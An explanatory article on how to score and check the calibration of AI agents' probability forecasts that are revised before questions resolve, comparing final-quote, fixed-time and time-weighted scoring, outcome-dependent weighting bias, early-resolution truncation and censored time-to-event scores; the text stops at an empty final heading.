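# Measuring the calibration and accuracy of AI forecasts that are revised before the outcome is known

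## What changes when a forecast can be revised

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number, such as 70%. Weather services, intelligence analysts and prediction-market traders have made such forecasts for decades, and AI agents (language models that work through many steps with tools such as a news search) now make them too. Evaluators compare the forecasts with what happened to measure accuracy, which is how close the probabilities came to the outcomes, and calibration, which is whether, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The standard methods assume one probability per event. An agent that follows the news may give dozens before the outcome is known, so its measured accuracy depends on which ones the evaluator counts.

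*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, includes a yes/no question on whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The benchmark poses the question as of July 1. Resolution, the moment when the question officially settles as YES or NO, comes with a release from the Office for National Statistics on August 13. A quote is the probability a forecaster states for one question at one time, and agents in this benchmark give only one quote per question. An agent that could return to the question on July 10 and August 12 would leave a forecast path, the sequence of its quotes from opening to resolution. Its latest quote is the standing quote, which evaluators treat as the agent's view until a new one replaces it.

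### Scoring a single quote

Most studies score a quote with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the quoted probability and x is 1 if the answer is YES and 0 if it is NO. Lower is better. A quote of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is YES and 0.64 if it is NO, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) originally defined the score for any number of outcomes as the sum of the squared errors over all of them. That doubles the score of a yes/no question, and some tournaments still use the doubled scale.

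Brier wanted a score that would leave forecasters no reason for "playing the system", his phrase for choosing a forecast by its effect on the score. The squared error has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of YES is q but quotes p. The score it should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the quote, and the first is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark for AI forecasters, states as a proposition that the expected score has a unique minimum at p = q, where it equals q(1 − q). A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 from quoting 70%, 0.25 from quoting 90% and 0.30 from quoting 100%.

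*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Some plausible-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For rolling a six with a fair die, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters can score better by exaggerating their confidence.

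The other common proper score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Higher is better and 0 is perfect. On the die, the honest 17% averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for a quote of 5% and −0.50 for 30%. The main difference from the Brier score is that the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the answer is NO, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% worsens the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecast of 100% would score minus infinity, which Metaculus prevents by keeping yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

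Several studies of language models report how often the outcome fell on the forecaster's side of 50%, which is easier to explain than either score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this is a poor main measure because it gives forecasters no reason to state an honest probability. A forecast of 51% gets the same credit as one of 99%.

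### Why calibration is only part of accuracy

A forecaster can be calibrated and still give its users almost no information. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days that the second forecaster calls 50%, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

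The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate what these two forecasters share from what divides them. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give a plain account of the split, which they go on to extend to weighted averages:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share b of them resolve YES, it equals b(1 − b), the score a forecaster would get by quoting b every time. For the other two terms, the evaluator groups the quotes into bins, such as one for all the 70% quotes, and finds how often the answer in each bin was YES. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a bin's quote and its YES frequency, averaged over the bins and weighted by the number of quotes in each. Discrimination is the squared gap between a bin's YES frequency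 and b, averaged in the same way. It is large when events given different quotes resolve YES at very different rates.

The rain example also has a variant in which the forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones but says only 75% and 25%.

| Forecast before wet / dry days | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
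| 75% / 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The timid forecaster in the last row is the only miscalibrated one of the three, yet it scores far better than the calibrated one that always says 50%. Its fault is also easy to repair: anyone who has seen its record can read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Zhu and Ebert make the general point in their teaching material on forecast verification. Statistical correction can always improve calibration after the fact, but it cannot supply discrimination that the forecasts lack. (Meteorologists call the two properties reliability and resolution. This second sense of "resolution" has nothing to do with the settling of a question.)

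Calibration is also possible without expertise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a procedure with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. Judging forecasters only by calibration can even make a more useful forecaster look worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become Pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to the rest. Its 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, so its calibration is worse, although its Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

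Calibration is still worth reporting alongside how well a forecaster separates YES events from NO events. As *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes, a forecaster that separates them well can earn a good Brier score while being overconfident, and anyone who weighs the probability against possible losses needs the number itself to be right.

The uncertainty term affects comparisons between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with fifty questions that are coin tosses and fifty about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. One that has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better. Gneiting and Raftery call scores directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly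 the same situations.

The same problem arises when comparing forecasts made on different dates for a single question, because the question's difficulty changes over time. The growth question is harder on July 1 than on August 12, when six more weeks of economic data are available.

### What the evaluator has to choose

When each question has only one forecast, the evaluator scores each forecast and averages the scores. If forecasts are revised, the evaluator must first decide which ones to count and how much weight to give each. A less obvious decision is whether to treat each forecast or each question as the unit of evidence. Evaluators commonly handle revised forecasts in four ways.

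Final-quote scoring counts only the last quote before resolution, so it measures how accurate the forecaster was after most of the news had come out.

Fixed-time scoring uses only the forecast in effect at a time chosen in advance, such as one week after the question opens. Metaculus calls the result a spot score.

Time-weighted scoring averages the score over the time a question is open, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. A bad forecast that stands for a month therefore worsens the score far more than one the forecaster corrects within the hour.

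All-quote pooling treats every quote on every question as a separate forecast and analyses them together. A question with thirty quotes therefore carries thirty times the weight of a question with one.

Practice varies even within Metaculus. It time-weights its ordinary scores, with an extra provision for questions that resolve early, but its tournaments for AI forecasters have mostly scored a single forecast per question. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (Metaculus, 2024) describes a tournament in which each question stayed open for 24 hours, leaving little time for news to arrive, and only the final forecast counted. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers from spring 2026, likewise ranks the bots by an average spot score. The Market Pulse tournament is an exception, because bots that enter it have to keep updating their forecasts for as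 long as a question is open (Metaculus, 2026).

Newer research environments are designed to allow revision, but they also differ in what they count. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays about three months of news to AI agents, which may revise their forecasts daily on 330 questions. Its main results use each agent's current forecast, or its last one if the question has resolved, and an appendix defines a time-weighted alternative. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a forecasting task in which agents may revise until a question resolves and earlier forecasts earn more credit. An agent that reaches the right answer late could therefore do well in *FutureSim*'s main results but badly in *ReLiveGym*.

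Scoring the forecast at resolution instead of averaging over the time a question was open can change a published score considerably. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Brier score of 0.126 for the site's community prediction, a running median of its users' forecasts, on questions resolved by March 13, 2023. A reader who looked up the same track record got 0.092 and asked whether something had changed. The figures differed only because the page scores the forecast at resolution by default, whereas 0.126 is the average over all the time that the questions were open.

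Whether the unit of evidence is the day or the question affects the average score, because questions stay open for different lengths of time. If an agent's daily scores average 0.30 on a question open for 100 days and 0.10 on one open for ten, the average of all 110 daily scores is 0.28, but the average of the two question scores is 0.20. The ACE programme was a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Merkle and Hartman explain that its organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so that questions that stayed open longer would not dominate the total.

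Equal weights don't determine how much evidence there is, though, because a hundred daily forecasts on one question share one outcome. If the agent's forecast stayed near 90% and the answer was NO, a pooled table shows a hundred failures at 90%, even though only one outcome went against the agent's forecasts.

### Two agents and one question

A small example shows how much the rules' results can differ. A question is open for ten days and resolves YES. Agent A forecasts 60% for the first eight days, then 90%, 95%, 97% and 98% for half a day each. Agent B forecasts 80% throughout.

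Agent A's five quotes have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.01, 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.0004. The last of these is its final-quote score. Their plain mean, which is what all-quote pooling amounts to on a single question, is 0.1738 / 5, or about 0.035. For the time-weighted mean, the first quote counts for eight days and each of the others for half a day:

(8 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0009 + 0.5 × 0.0004) / 10 ≈ 0.129.

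Agent B scores 0.04 by every method, because its quote never changes.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final quote | 0.0004 | 0.04 | A |
| Mean over submitted quotes | 0.035 | 0.04 | A |
| Time-weighted mean | 0.129 | 0.04 | B |

Two rules put A ahead, and one puts B ahead by a factor of three. The result of fixed-time scoring depends on the time chosen. At noon on day 5, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.04, so B is ahead, but A is ahead at any moment in the last two days. The rules also disagree under the log score, where higher is better, so the disagreement does not come from squaring the errors. A leads on the final quote (−0.02 against −0.22) and on the mean over quotes (−0.14 against −0.22), but trails on the time-weighted mean (−0.42 against −0.22).

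The reversal comes from the timing of A's revisions. Four of its five quotes fall in the last two days, so the plain mean gives those days 80% of the weight, although they make up only 20% of the time the question was open. Someone who consulted A on a random day would most likely have seen 60%, but someone who needed a number only on the last evening would have seen 98% and been better off with A.

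The example doesn't show which agent is calibrated. A single question has a single outcome, so the observed frequency of YES is 100%, which only a quote of 100% could match. To test B's calibration, an evaluator would need many separate questions on which B said 80%, and would count how many resolved YES. The example is also not good evidence that B was the better forecaster during the first eight days. If the chance of YES was 60% then, A was exactly right and B was lucky. In that case, before the outcome was known, A's quote would have had an expected Brier score of 0.24 and B's 0.28. Whether A's late climb was a sound response to news is a separate question, which depends partly on whether the climb was predictable from what A already knew.

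## Why a quote's weight must not depend on the outcome

Agents A and B changed places because the rules weighted their quotes differently. Many weightings are defensible, since people need forecasts at different times. But if a quote's weight depends on how the question resolves, even a perfect forecaster can look miscalibrated and can improve its score by quoting probabilities that differ from its actual estimates.

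### The condition and its proof

Let p and x be the quote and the outcome, as in the Brier score, and let w be the weight that the evaluator gives the quote. Write K for everything the forecaster knew at the time, and suppose that p is the true probability of YES given K. Over all the ways events could unfold from there, x averages p, so the gap x − p averages zero. If K also determines the weight, then w multiplies every possible gap by the same number, and

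E[w(x − p) | K] = w · E[x − p | K] = 0.

By the law of iterated expectations, the overall average of w(x − p) equals the average of its averages within each state of knowledge. Each of those is zero here, so E[w(x − p)] = 0. This holds for every quote, so the total weighted gap has an expected value of zero for any number of quotes and questions.

The proof holds even if the quotes are not independent. Thirty quotes on one question share an outcome, so their gaps all have the same sign, which makes the total noisier without biasing it. The proof also covers calibration within a bin. An evaluator can give weight 1 to quotes near 70% and weight 0 to all others, because the quote itself is part of the information available to the forecaster.

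A. P. Dawid proved a long-run version for daily weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A tester chooses days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, such as picking days with a forecast near 30% or days that follow a wet day. The tester then compares the average forecast for those days with the share of them on which it rained. A forecaster with consistent beliefs is certain that the two figures will converge as the number of chosen days grows. Dawid points out that this fails if the choice can depend on the day's own weather, since a tester could pick only dry days and make the observed frequency of rain zero. Each of his forecasts concerns a different day, whereas a forecast path contains several quotes on the same question, so with forecast paths the averages settle only as the number of questions grows, not just the number of quotes.

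If the weight does depend on later events, let w₁ be its average when the answer is YES and w₀ its average when the answer is NO. Then

E[w(x − p) | K] = p(1 − p)w₁ − (1 − p)p·w₀ = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀).

For any quote strictly between 0% and 100%, this is zero only when w₁ = w₀. Dropping quotes by tossing a coin after the event introduces no bias, but tending to give quotes more weight when the answer is YES will make YES seem to come up more often than the quotes implied.

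The incentives change too. A forecaster who believes q and reports r expects a weighted Brier score of

q·w₁(1 − r)² + (1 − q)w₀·r²,

which is lowest at r = q·w₁ / (q·w₁ + (1 − q)w₀). In terms of odds, the best report is the true odds multiplied by w₁/w₀. Any other strictly proper score gives the same answer, because the weights act exactly like a change in the probabilities of YES and NO.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives this result for outcomes of any kind and shows how badly weighting by outcome can mislead. In its simulation, the outcome is a number with a predictable part and a random part. A perfect forecaster forecasts the predictable part, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. In the cases where the outcome is in the top 5%, the errors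 are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist looks better. Roughly the same thing happens when the public looks back at forecasts only after a financial crisis or an earthquake.

Sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. If a calibrated forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 events, about 60 will happen and look underpredicted, and about 40 will not happen and look overpredicted.

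An evaluator might still have good reason to care more about errors in some outcomes than in others. The philosopher Levinstein claims that no strictly proper score with certain standard properties, including additivity, can allow for this. Janda (2023) disputes the claim in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*.

### Early resolution in a two-day example

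When questions can resolve early, evaluators can accidentally make a quote's weight depend on the outcome, because how long a question stays open is then often a clue to its answer.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen within two days. Each event has a 20% chance on each day, and a question resolves YES as soon as its event happens. A perfect forecaster says 36% on day 1, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and 20% on day 2 if the question is still open. On average, 20 questions resolve YES on day 1, 16 of the remaining 80 resolve YES on day 2, and 64 resolve NO.

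If the evaluator counts each question once for every day it is open, the forecaster correctly appears calibrated. On day 1 it quotes 36% on 100 questions, and 36 of them eventually resolve YES. On day 2 it quotes 20% on the 80 questions still open, and 16 of them resolve YES. The other 20 questions have no day-2 quote, but this doesn't bias the result, because everyone knows at the start of day 2 which questions are still open.

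Now suppose that the evaluator first averages within each question over the days it was actually open, as in a mean daily Brier score, so that every question counts equally. The quotes then have these weights:

| Questions | Result | Weight of the 36% quote | Weight of the 20% quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | YES on day 1 | 1 | none given |
| 16 | YES on day 2 | ½ | ½ |
| 64 | NO | ½ | ½ |

The 36% quotes have a total weight of 20 + 8 + 32 = 60, of which 28 falls on questions that resolved YES. These questions therefore appear to resolve YES 28/60 = 46.7% of the time. A forecaster would get its best average score by quoting 46.7% on day 1, even when its own estimate is the correct 36%. The 20% quotes are unaffected, since each has weight ½ whatever happens on day 2.

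Scoring only the last quote is worse. A 36% quote on day 1 is the last one only if the event happens that day, so these quotes appear to come true 100% of the time, and a forecaster would score best by quoting 100% on day 1. Using lead times counted back from resolution has the same defect, because nobody knows on the day of the quote how much time is left.

The bias is upward here because only a YES can be known early. The same averaging would reward quotes that are too low on a question where only a NO can be known early, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until June.

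### Dividing by the scheduled length

The remedy is to divide by the question's scheduled duration, and to give every forecaster the same constant score for the time between resolution and the scheduled close. The 36% quote then has weight ½ on all 100 questions. Metaculus uses this method and calls it score truncation. Its example is a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve YES at any time but NO only in 2030. Without truncation, a forecaster could start near 100%, while only YES was possible, and lower the forecast towards the end.

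The three columns below show the average Brier score in the two-day example for three possible quotes on day 1, each followed by an honest quote of 20% on day 2. The constant after resolution is zero.

| Quote on day 1 | Average over days open | Last quote only | Divided by scheduled length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (honest) | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.179 |
| 46.7% | 0.213 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 100% | 0.384 | 0.128 | 0.384 |

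The honest quote has the best score only in the last column. In that column, each day can be treated as a separate question, scored with an ordinary Brier score and a known weight, so the forecaster does best by quoting what it believes that day.

The constant does not change which forecast is best, because the forecaster cannot affect how much of the constant it receives. In the example, a constant c applies to half the scheduled time on the 20% of questions that resolve on day 1, so it adds 0.1c to the average whatever the forecaster said. With c = 0.25, every number in the last column rises by 0.025 and 36% is still best.

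The constant does matter for other comparisons. Metaculus uses zero on its Baseline score, which is what a 50% forecast earns. The equivalent constant on the Brier scale is 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast there. Zero is a perfect Brier score, so using it would give an undeservedly good average to a forecaster who picked questions likely to resolve early.

A scoring rule can also affect whether people take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a dispute over the points Metaculus used at the time. Everyone agreed that the points were proper, but on many questions even the worst possible forecast earned some, so anyone who wanted points should have answered every question without much research. A proper score gives people who have decided to answer a reason to forecast honestly, but it doesn't determine whether answering is worthwhile.

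The argument also assumes that the quotes do not influence when the question resolves or what the evaluator asks next. Ling and Manek show in *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions* that proper scores can reward dishonest answers when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Metaculus moved to time-averaged scores in October 2016, partly to fix its treatment of early resolutions. The announcement, Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), lists as a disadvantage that a last-minute prediction now had very little impact, and suggests possibly taking a fraction of the score from the final prediction. If "final" had meant the last prediction before resolution, this would have brought back some of the bias. In the two-day example, taking a quarter of the score from the last quote makes 43.5% the best report on day 1.

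### The critique of Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site run by a company that grew out of the winning team in the ACE tournament. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that its scoring rule was not proper. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over time and multiplied it by the participation rate, the share of the question's duration for which the forecaster had an active forecast. It measured duration up to the actual resolution rather than the scheduled end, so someone who forecast from the start of a 100-day question that resolved on day 10 had a participation rate of 100% instead of 10%.

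If the question opens at t₀, the forecaster starts at t₁ and the question resolves at t₂, the score is

1/(t₂ − t₀) × (the Brier score added up from t₁ to t₂).

Their remedy is to replace t₂ in the divisor with the scheduled close, which is what Metaculus does. (Confusingly, they call this *not* truncating the participation rate, while Metaculus calls it truncation.)

Their main example is an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, everyone can see that the answer will be NO, but the question doesn't resolve until a year has passed. The quote for those two weeks therefore has a weight of 1 if the event happens and 2/52 if it does not, so w₁/w₀ is 26. Multiplying the true odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 26 to 9, so the best report is 74%, even though the true probability is 10%.

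The best report can get arbitrarily close to 100%, because the weight on NO shrinks as the early window gets shorter. For a 1% chance confined to the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen give the best report as 99.86%, but this is an error. Their formula gives about 88%, which is still far above the true 1%.

The flaw may also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. "Extremizing" means pushing a group's average probability towards 0% or 100%, and the Good Judgment team used it in the ACE tournament. Sempere and Lawsen give a case where the true probability is 60% during the first half of a question and 0% afterwards. Under the flawed rule, raising the 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150, so a researcher tuning a method to this score could wrongly conclude that the exaggerated forecasts are more accurate. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the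 effect on the published findings is small. Good Judgment told them it already knew of the problem and had raised it during the tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. It also said that the private platform used by its best forecasters had a proper rule.

The mathematics is sound, but there is little evidence that forecasters responded to the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before April 23, 2021, where the crowd's probability started much higher than they thought reasonable. They do not think anyone inflated it deliberately. One question is not enough to separate the effect of the scoring rule from an ordinary overestimate.

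The critique describes Good Judgment Open as it was in 2021, and the site may have changed its rule since. CSET-Foretell, which the paper also criticizes, became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND has since ended the programme and keeps the site only as an archive.

Dividing by the scheduled length would not fix a related problem, which is that forecasters can apply an outcome-dependent weight of their own. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell who was considering whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook on antitrust grounds by January 2025. A YES would bring points soon, but a NO would take years to arrive, and the forecaster expected not to care by then. Someone who believes the chance is 30%, and cares half as much about a score that arrives years later with a NO, does best by quoting 46%.

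### Small scores for correct forecasts

Truncation makes scores harder to understand. On Metaculus's Baseline score, where higher is better, an 80% forecast that stands for the whole of a one-year question earns +68 if the answer is YES. If the question resolves YES after ten days, the same forecast earns 68 × 10/365, or about +1.9. Metaculus has an FAQ entry headed "Why did I get a small score when I was right?", and according to Sempere and Lawsen it added one because new users were surprised so often.

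With Brier scores the effect goes the other way, and readers may not notice it. A forecast of 80% that turns out wrong ten days into a one-year question gets 0.64 × 10/365, or about 0.018, which would be an excellent score on the ordinary Brier scale. An average that includes many questions that resolved early therefore can't be compared with an average from a test with a single forecast per question.

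An evaluator can publish a more readable number by adding up the daily scores on all questions and dividing by the total number of days each question was open, summed over all questions. In the two-day example this gives 35.84/180, or 0.199, which is the average Brier score of a quote on an open day. The divisor still depends slightly on the outcomes, since one more question resolving on day 1 would change it from 180 to 179, but with 100 questions the effect on incentives is negligible. With only one question, this method is the same as averaging over the days open, so the full bias returns. Questions that stay open longer also count for more, which the ACE organisers wanted to avoid.

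A site can also add up the scores without dividing them. This too satisfies the condition, since an hour's weight does not depend on when the question ends. The basketball site Cleaning the Glass, according to its *Predict Scoring FAQ*, compares each forecaster with the crowd's median for every hour a question was open, and a season-long forecast that is right from the beginning earns the most points. The comparison with the crowd matters because, with raw Brier scores, every extra hour would add a penalty and the best total would go to someone who never forecast.

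### Forecasting the date instead

Many questions that can resolve early are about when something will happen, so an evaluator can ask for the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates. In the two-day example, on day 1 the forecaster would give a 20% chance that it happens by the end of day 1 and a 36% chance that it happens by the end of day 2. The evaluator can score the 20% that evening, even on the 80 questions that are still open, because on those the event did not happen by the end of day 1.

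Scoring only the events that have already occurred is a tempting mistake. By the end of day 2, 36 events have occurred, 20 on day 1 and 16 on day 2. For those cases alone, the best forecast would have been a 56% chance (20/36) of the event occurring by the end of day 1 and a 100% chance by the end of day 2.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out how to do this properly. Right-censoring means that the record shows only that an event had not happened by some time, which they call the horizon. Their method starts from the continuous ranked probability score, which takes the Brier score for "the event will have happened by time s" and adds it up over every s. Cutting this off at a horizon τ gives

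∫₀^τ (1{t ≤ s} − F(s))² ds,

where F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, t is when it actually happens, and 1{t ≤ s} is 1 if it has happened by s and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can calculate every part of this at time τ even if the event has not happened, and every date up to τ has the same weight in all cases.

A logarithmic version of the score uses the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual time if the event happens before τ. Otherwise, it uses the probability the forecaster gave to the event taking longer than τ.

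The simulation follows 10,000 products that fail after three stages, which last three, two and one months on average. One forecaster knows how long the first two stages will take for each product and has the right distribution for the last. A pessimist has the same information but expects the last stage to be half as long as it really is. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. On those products alone, the pessimist looks better, scoring 0.237 against the first forecaster's 0.315 (lower is better). With the corrected score and a horizon of six months, the first forecaster does better, scoring 0.232 against the pessimist's 0.275.

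Survival-CRPS, an existing method designed for censored data, also ranks the pessimist first. It adds up a forecast's errors over the dates up to the horizon, and includes later dates only if the event happened by the horizon. This rewards forecasters for putting too much probability on early dates.

Taggart and colleagues also allow for events that may never happen, which is necessary for most questions with a deadline. They apply the method to flood forecasts for eight places in an Australian river catchment. The river stayed below the lowest flood threshold for the whole seven-day forecast more than 81% of the time, so scoring only the floods would have discarded most of the evidence.

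The method can score forecasts of the median and other percentiles, but not of the average date. Two forecasters may agree on every probability up to the horizon and still have very different averages because one expects a few very long delays. A record that stops at the horizon can't show which of them is right.

If two forecasters are both imperfect, which one scores better can also depend on the length of the horizon. In the simulation, an optimistic forecaster with detailed information scores better than an unbiased but less informed one at six months (0.380 against 0.440) and worse at twelve (0.943 against 0.920).

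The proofs assume a common horizon fixed in advance, such as 30 days after each forecast. If an evaluator instead scores all of an agent's forecasts on the same calendar date, forecasts from January have a much longer horizon than those from May. Their average scores may then differ because of the horizon rather than a change in the agent's skill.

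## Scoring only the last quote or the quote at a set time

Scoring the last quote measures how well an agent forecasts when it has the most information, while scoring the quote at a set time can measure how well it forecasts when the outcome is still in doubt. Both approaches produce one quote per question, so the evaluator can use the standard methods for single forecasts.

### What final-quote scoring leaves out

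Scoring only the last quote rewards dishonest forecasts on questions that can resolve early, as the two-day example showed. The rule has other faults even when every question resolves on a date known in advance.

Scoring only the last quote rewards waiting. Suppose one agent gives 90% a month before a parliamentary vote and keeps to it. Another gives no forecast until the final evening, when party leaders announce how their members will vote, and then gives 97%. If the bill passes, the early agent's squared error is 0.01 and the late one's is 0.0009, so the late one ranks higher although its forecast came too late for anyone to act on. An agent with a limited budget for news searches would do best to spend all of it on the last day.

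Final-quote scoring also leaves out earlier errors. An agent that forecast 5% for eleven months before switching to 97% gets the same score as one that forecast 97% from the start. A developer who compares two versions of an agent by their final quotes can't tell whether one of them reached an accurate forecast sooner.

Forecasts may gain much of their accuracy on the last day. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a 30% forecast. They collected the last price of 46,282 contracts and, where available, the prices at 24-hour intervals back to ten days before the market closed. For contracts that traded throughout those ten days, the average gap between price and outcome narrowed a little each day and then fell steeply on the last. Scoring only the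 closing prices would make the market look more accurate than it was even a day earlier.

### Time before the event and time before resolution

The last quote may be made after the outcome is already known, so it may not be a forecast. Suppose a country votes on a Tuesday, broadcasters name the winner on Wednesday morning, and a forecasting site resolves the question three weeks later, after the official count. An agent gives the eventual winner 55% on Monday evening and 97% after the broadcasters name the winner. Its final quote has a Brier score of 0.0009, but its Monday quote, its last before the vote, scores 0.2025.

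Scoring the quote from one day before resolution doesn't help, because that day also falls weeks after the result became public. On a second site that resolves as soon as the broadcasters agree, the same rule would pick Tuesday morning's quote. An agent that gave identical quotes on both sites would score far better on the slower site.

This problem affected *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of insider trading that measures how much of a price movement happened before the news became public. Its pilot used the price 24 hours before resolution as a stand-in for the price before the news. The authors expected more leakage in political and regulatory markets but found more signs of it in a comparison group made up mainly of sports results and counts, such as the number of someone's tweets. A market on a football match resolves almost as soon as the match ends, so the price 24 hours earlier comes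 before the news. A verdict or an election call often comes hours or days before its market resolves, so the price 24 hours before resolution may already reflect it.

Evaluators therefore need to record when the answer became public as well as when the question resolved. For an election, they can score the quote standing on the evening before the polls open, a time known in advance. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studies bets on a city's maximum temperature and similarly counts back from the day's temperature peak instead of from settlement. A fixed hour such as 3 p.m. would be safer, because the time of the peak becomes clear only afterwards. For events with no scheduled date, such as a resignation, counting back from the event creates a more serious bias.

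### Three ways to set the clock

An evaluator can set the scoring time by counting forward from the question's opening, back from its scheduled close, or back from its actual resolution. Only the first two are safe for questions that can resolve early.

Suppose 10,000 questions each ask whether a different event will happen within ten days. Each day, every event that hasn't happened yet has a 5% chance of happening. A question resolves YES on the evening of the day its event happens, or NO on the evening of day 10 if the event hasn't happened. A perfect forecaster gives a quote every morning while the question is open, starting at 40% and falling to 5% on day 10 as fewer days remain.

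| Clock | Quote that counts | Questions scored | Average quote | Share resolving YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since opening | Morning of day 3 | 9,025 | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Time before scheduled close | Morning of day 8 | 6,983 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Time before actual resolution | Morning two days before the day of resolution | 9,025 | 19.2% | 33.7% |

The perfect forecaster looks badly miscalibrated in the last row. If the answer is NO, the quote that counts is always the one from day 8. A quote from days 1 to 7 counts only if the event happened two days later, so every early quote that counts belongs to a question that resolved YES. These quotes look too low, although the forecaster was right to give between 19% and 40%. The day-8 quotes look too high, because the forecaster gave 14.3% but only 5% of those that count resolve YES.

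The choice of date can also reveal the answer to an AI system tested on past questions. If the evaluator always asks two days before resolution, a system that receives a question on day 3 could infer that the event is about to happen. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, where they let a system read only the news published up to a simulated date. They decided against spacing these dates between a question's opening and its actual resolution, though they saw the appeal of giving every question the same number of dates. A question of the form "will this happen by a certain date" resolves early only if the answer is YES, so dates spaced that way could reveal the answer.

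The method places five dates between a question's opening and its scheduled close, at growing intervals. If the opening and close are D days apart, the dates fall (D − 1)^(k/5) days after opening, for k from 1 to 5. For example, one question asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. It opened on April 17 and was due to close on April 30, so the dates fall about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after opening. Starship lifted off on April 20, so only the first two dates count. Across all questions, the method keeps 86% of the dates.

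The dates are sound, but the averaging brings back some of the bias. Halawi and colleagues average each question's scores over the dates that remain, and then average across questions. Each of the two Starship quotes therefore has a weight of one half, but would have had a weight of one fifth if the rocket had not launched. Dividing each question's total score by five, however many dates remain, would remove the difference.

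Counting from a question's opening excludes few questions, but a week after opening, one question may have a day left and another a year. Counting back from the scheduled close gives every question the same time remaining, but excludes those that have already resolved (30% in the example above). The scheduled close can also be a poor guide to when the answer will be known. On average, questions in Halawi and colleagues' data were scheduled to close after about 70 days but resolved after 42.

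### Spot scores on Metaculus

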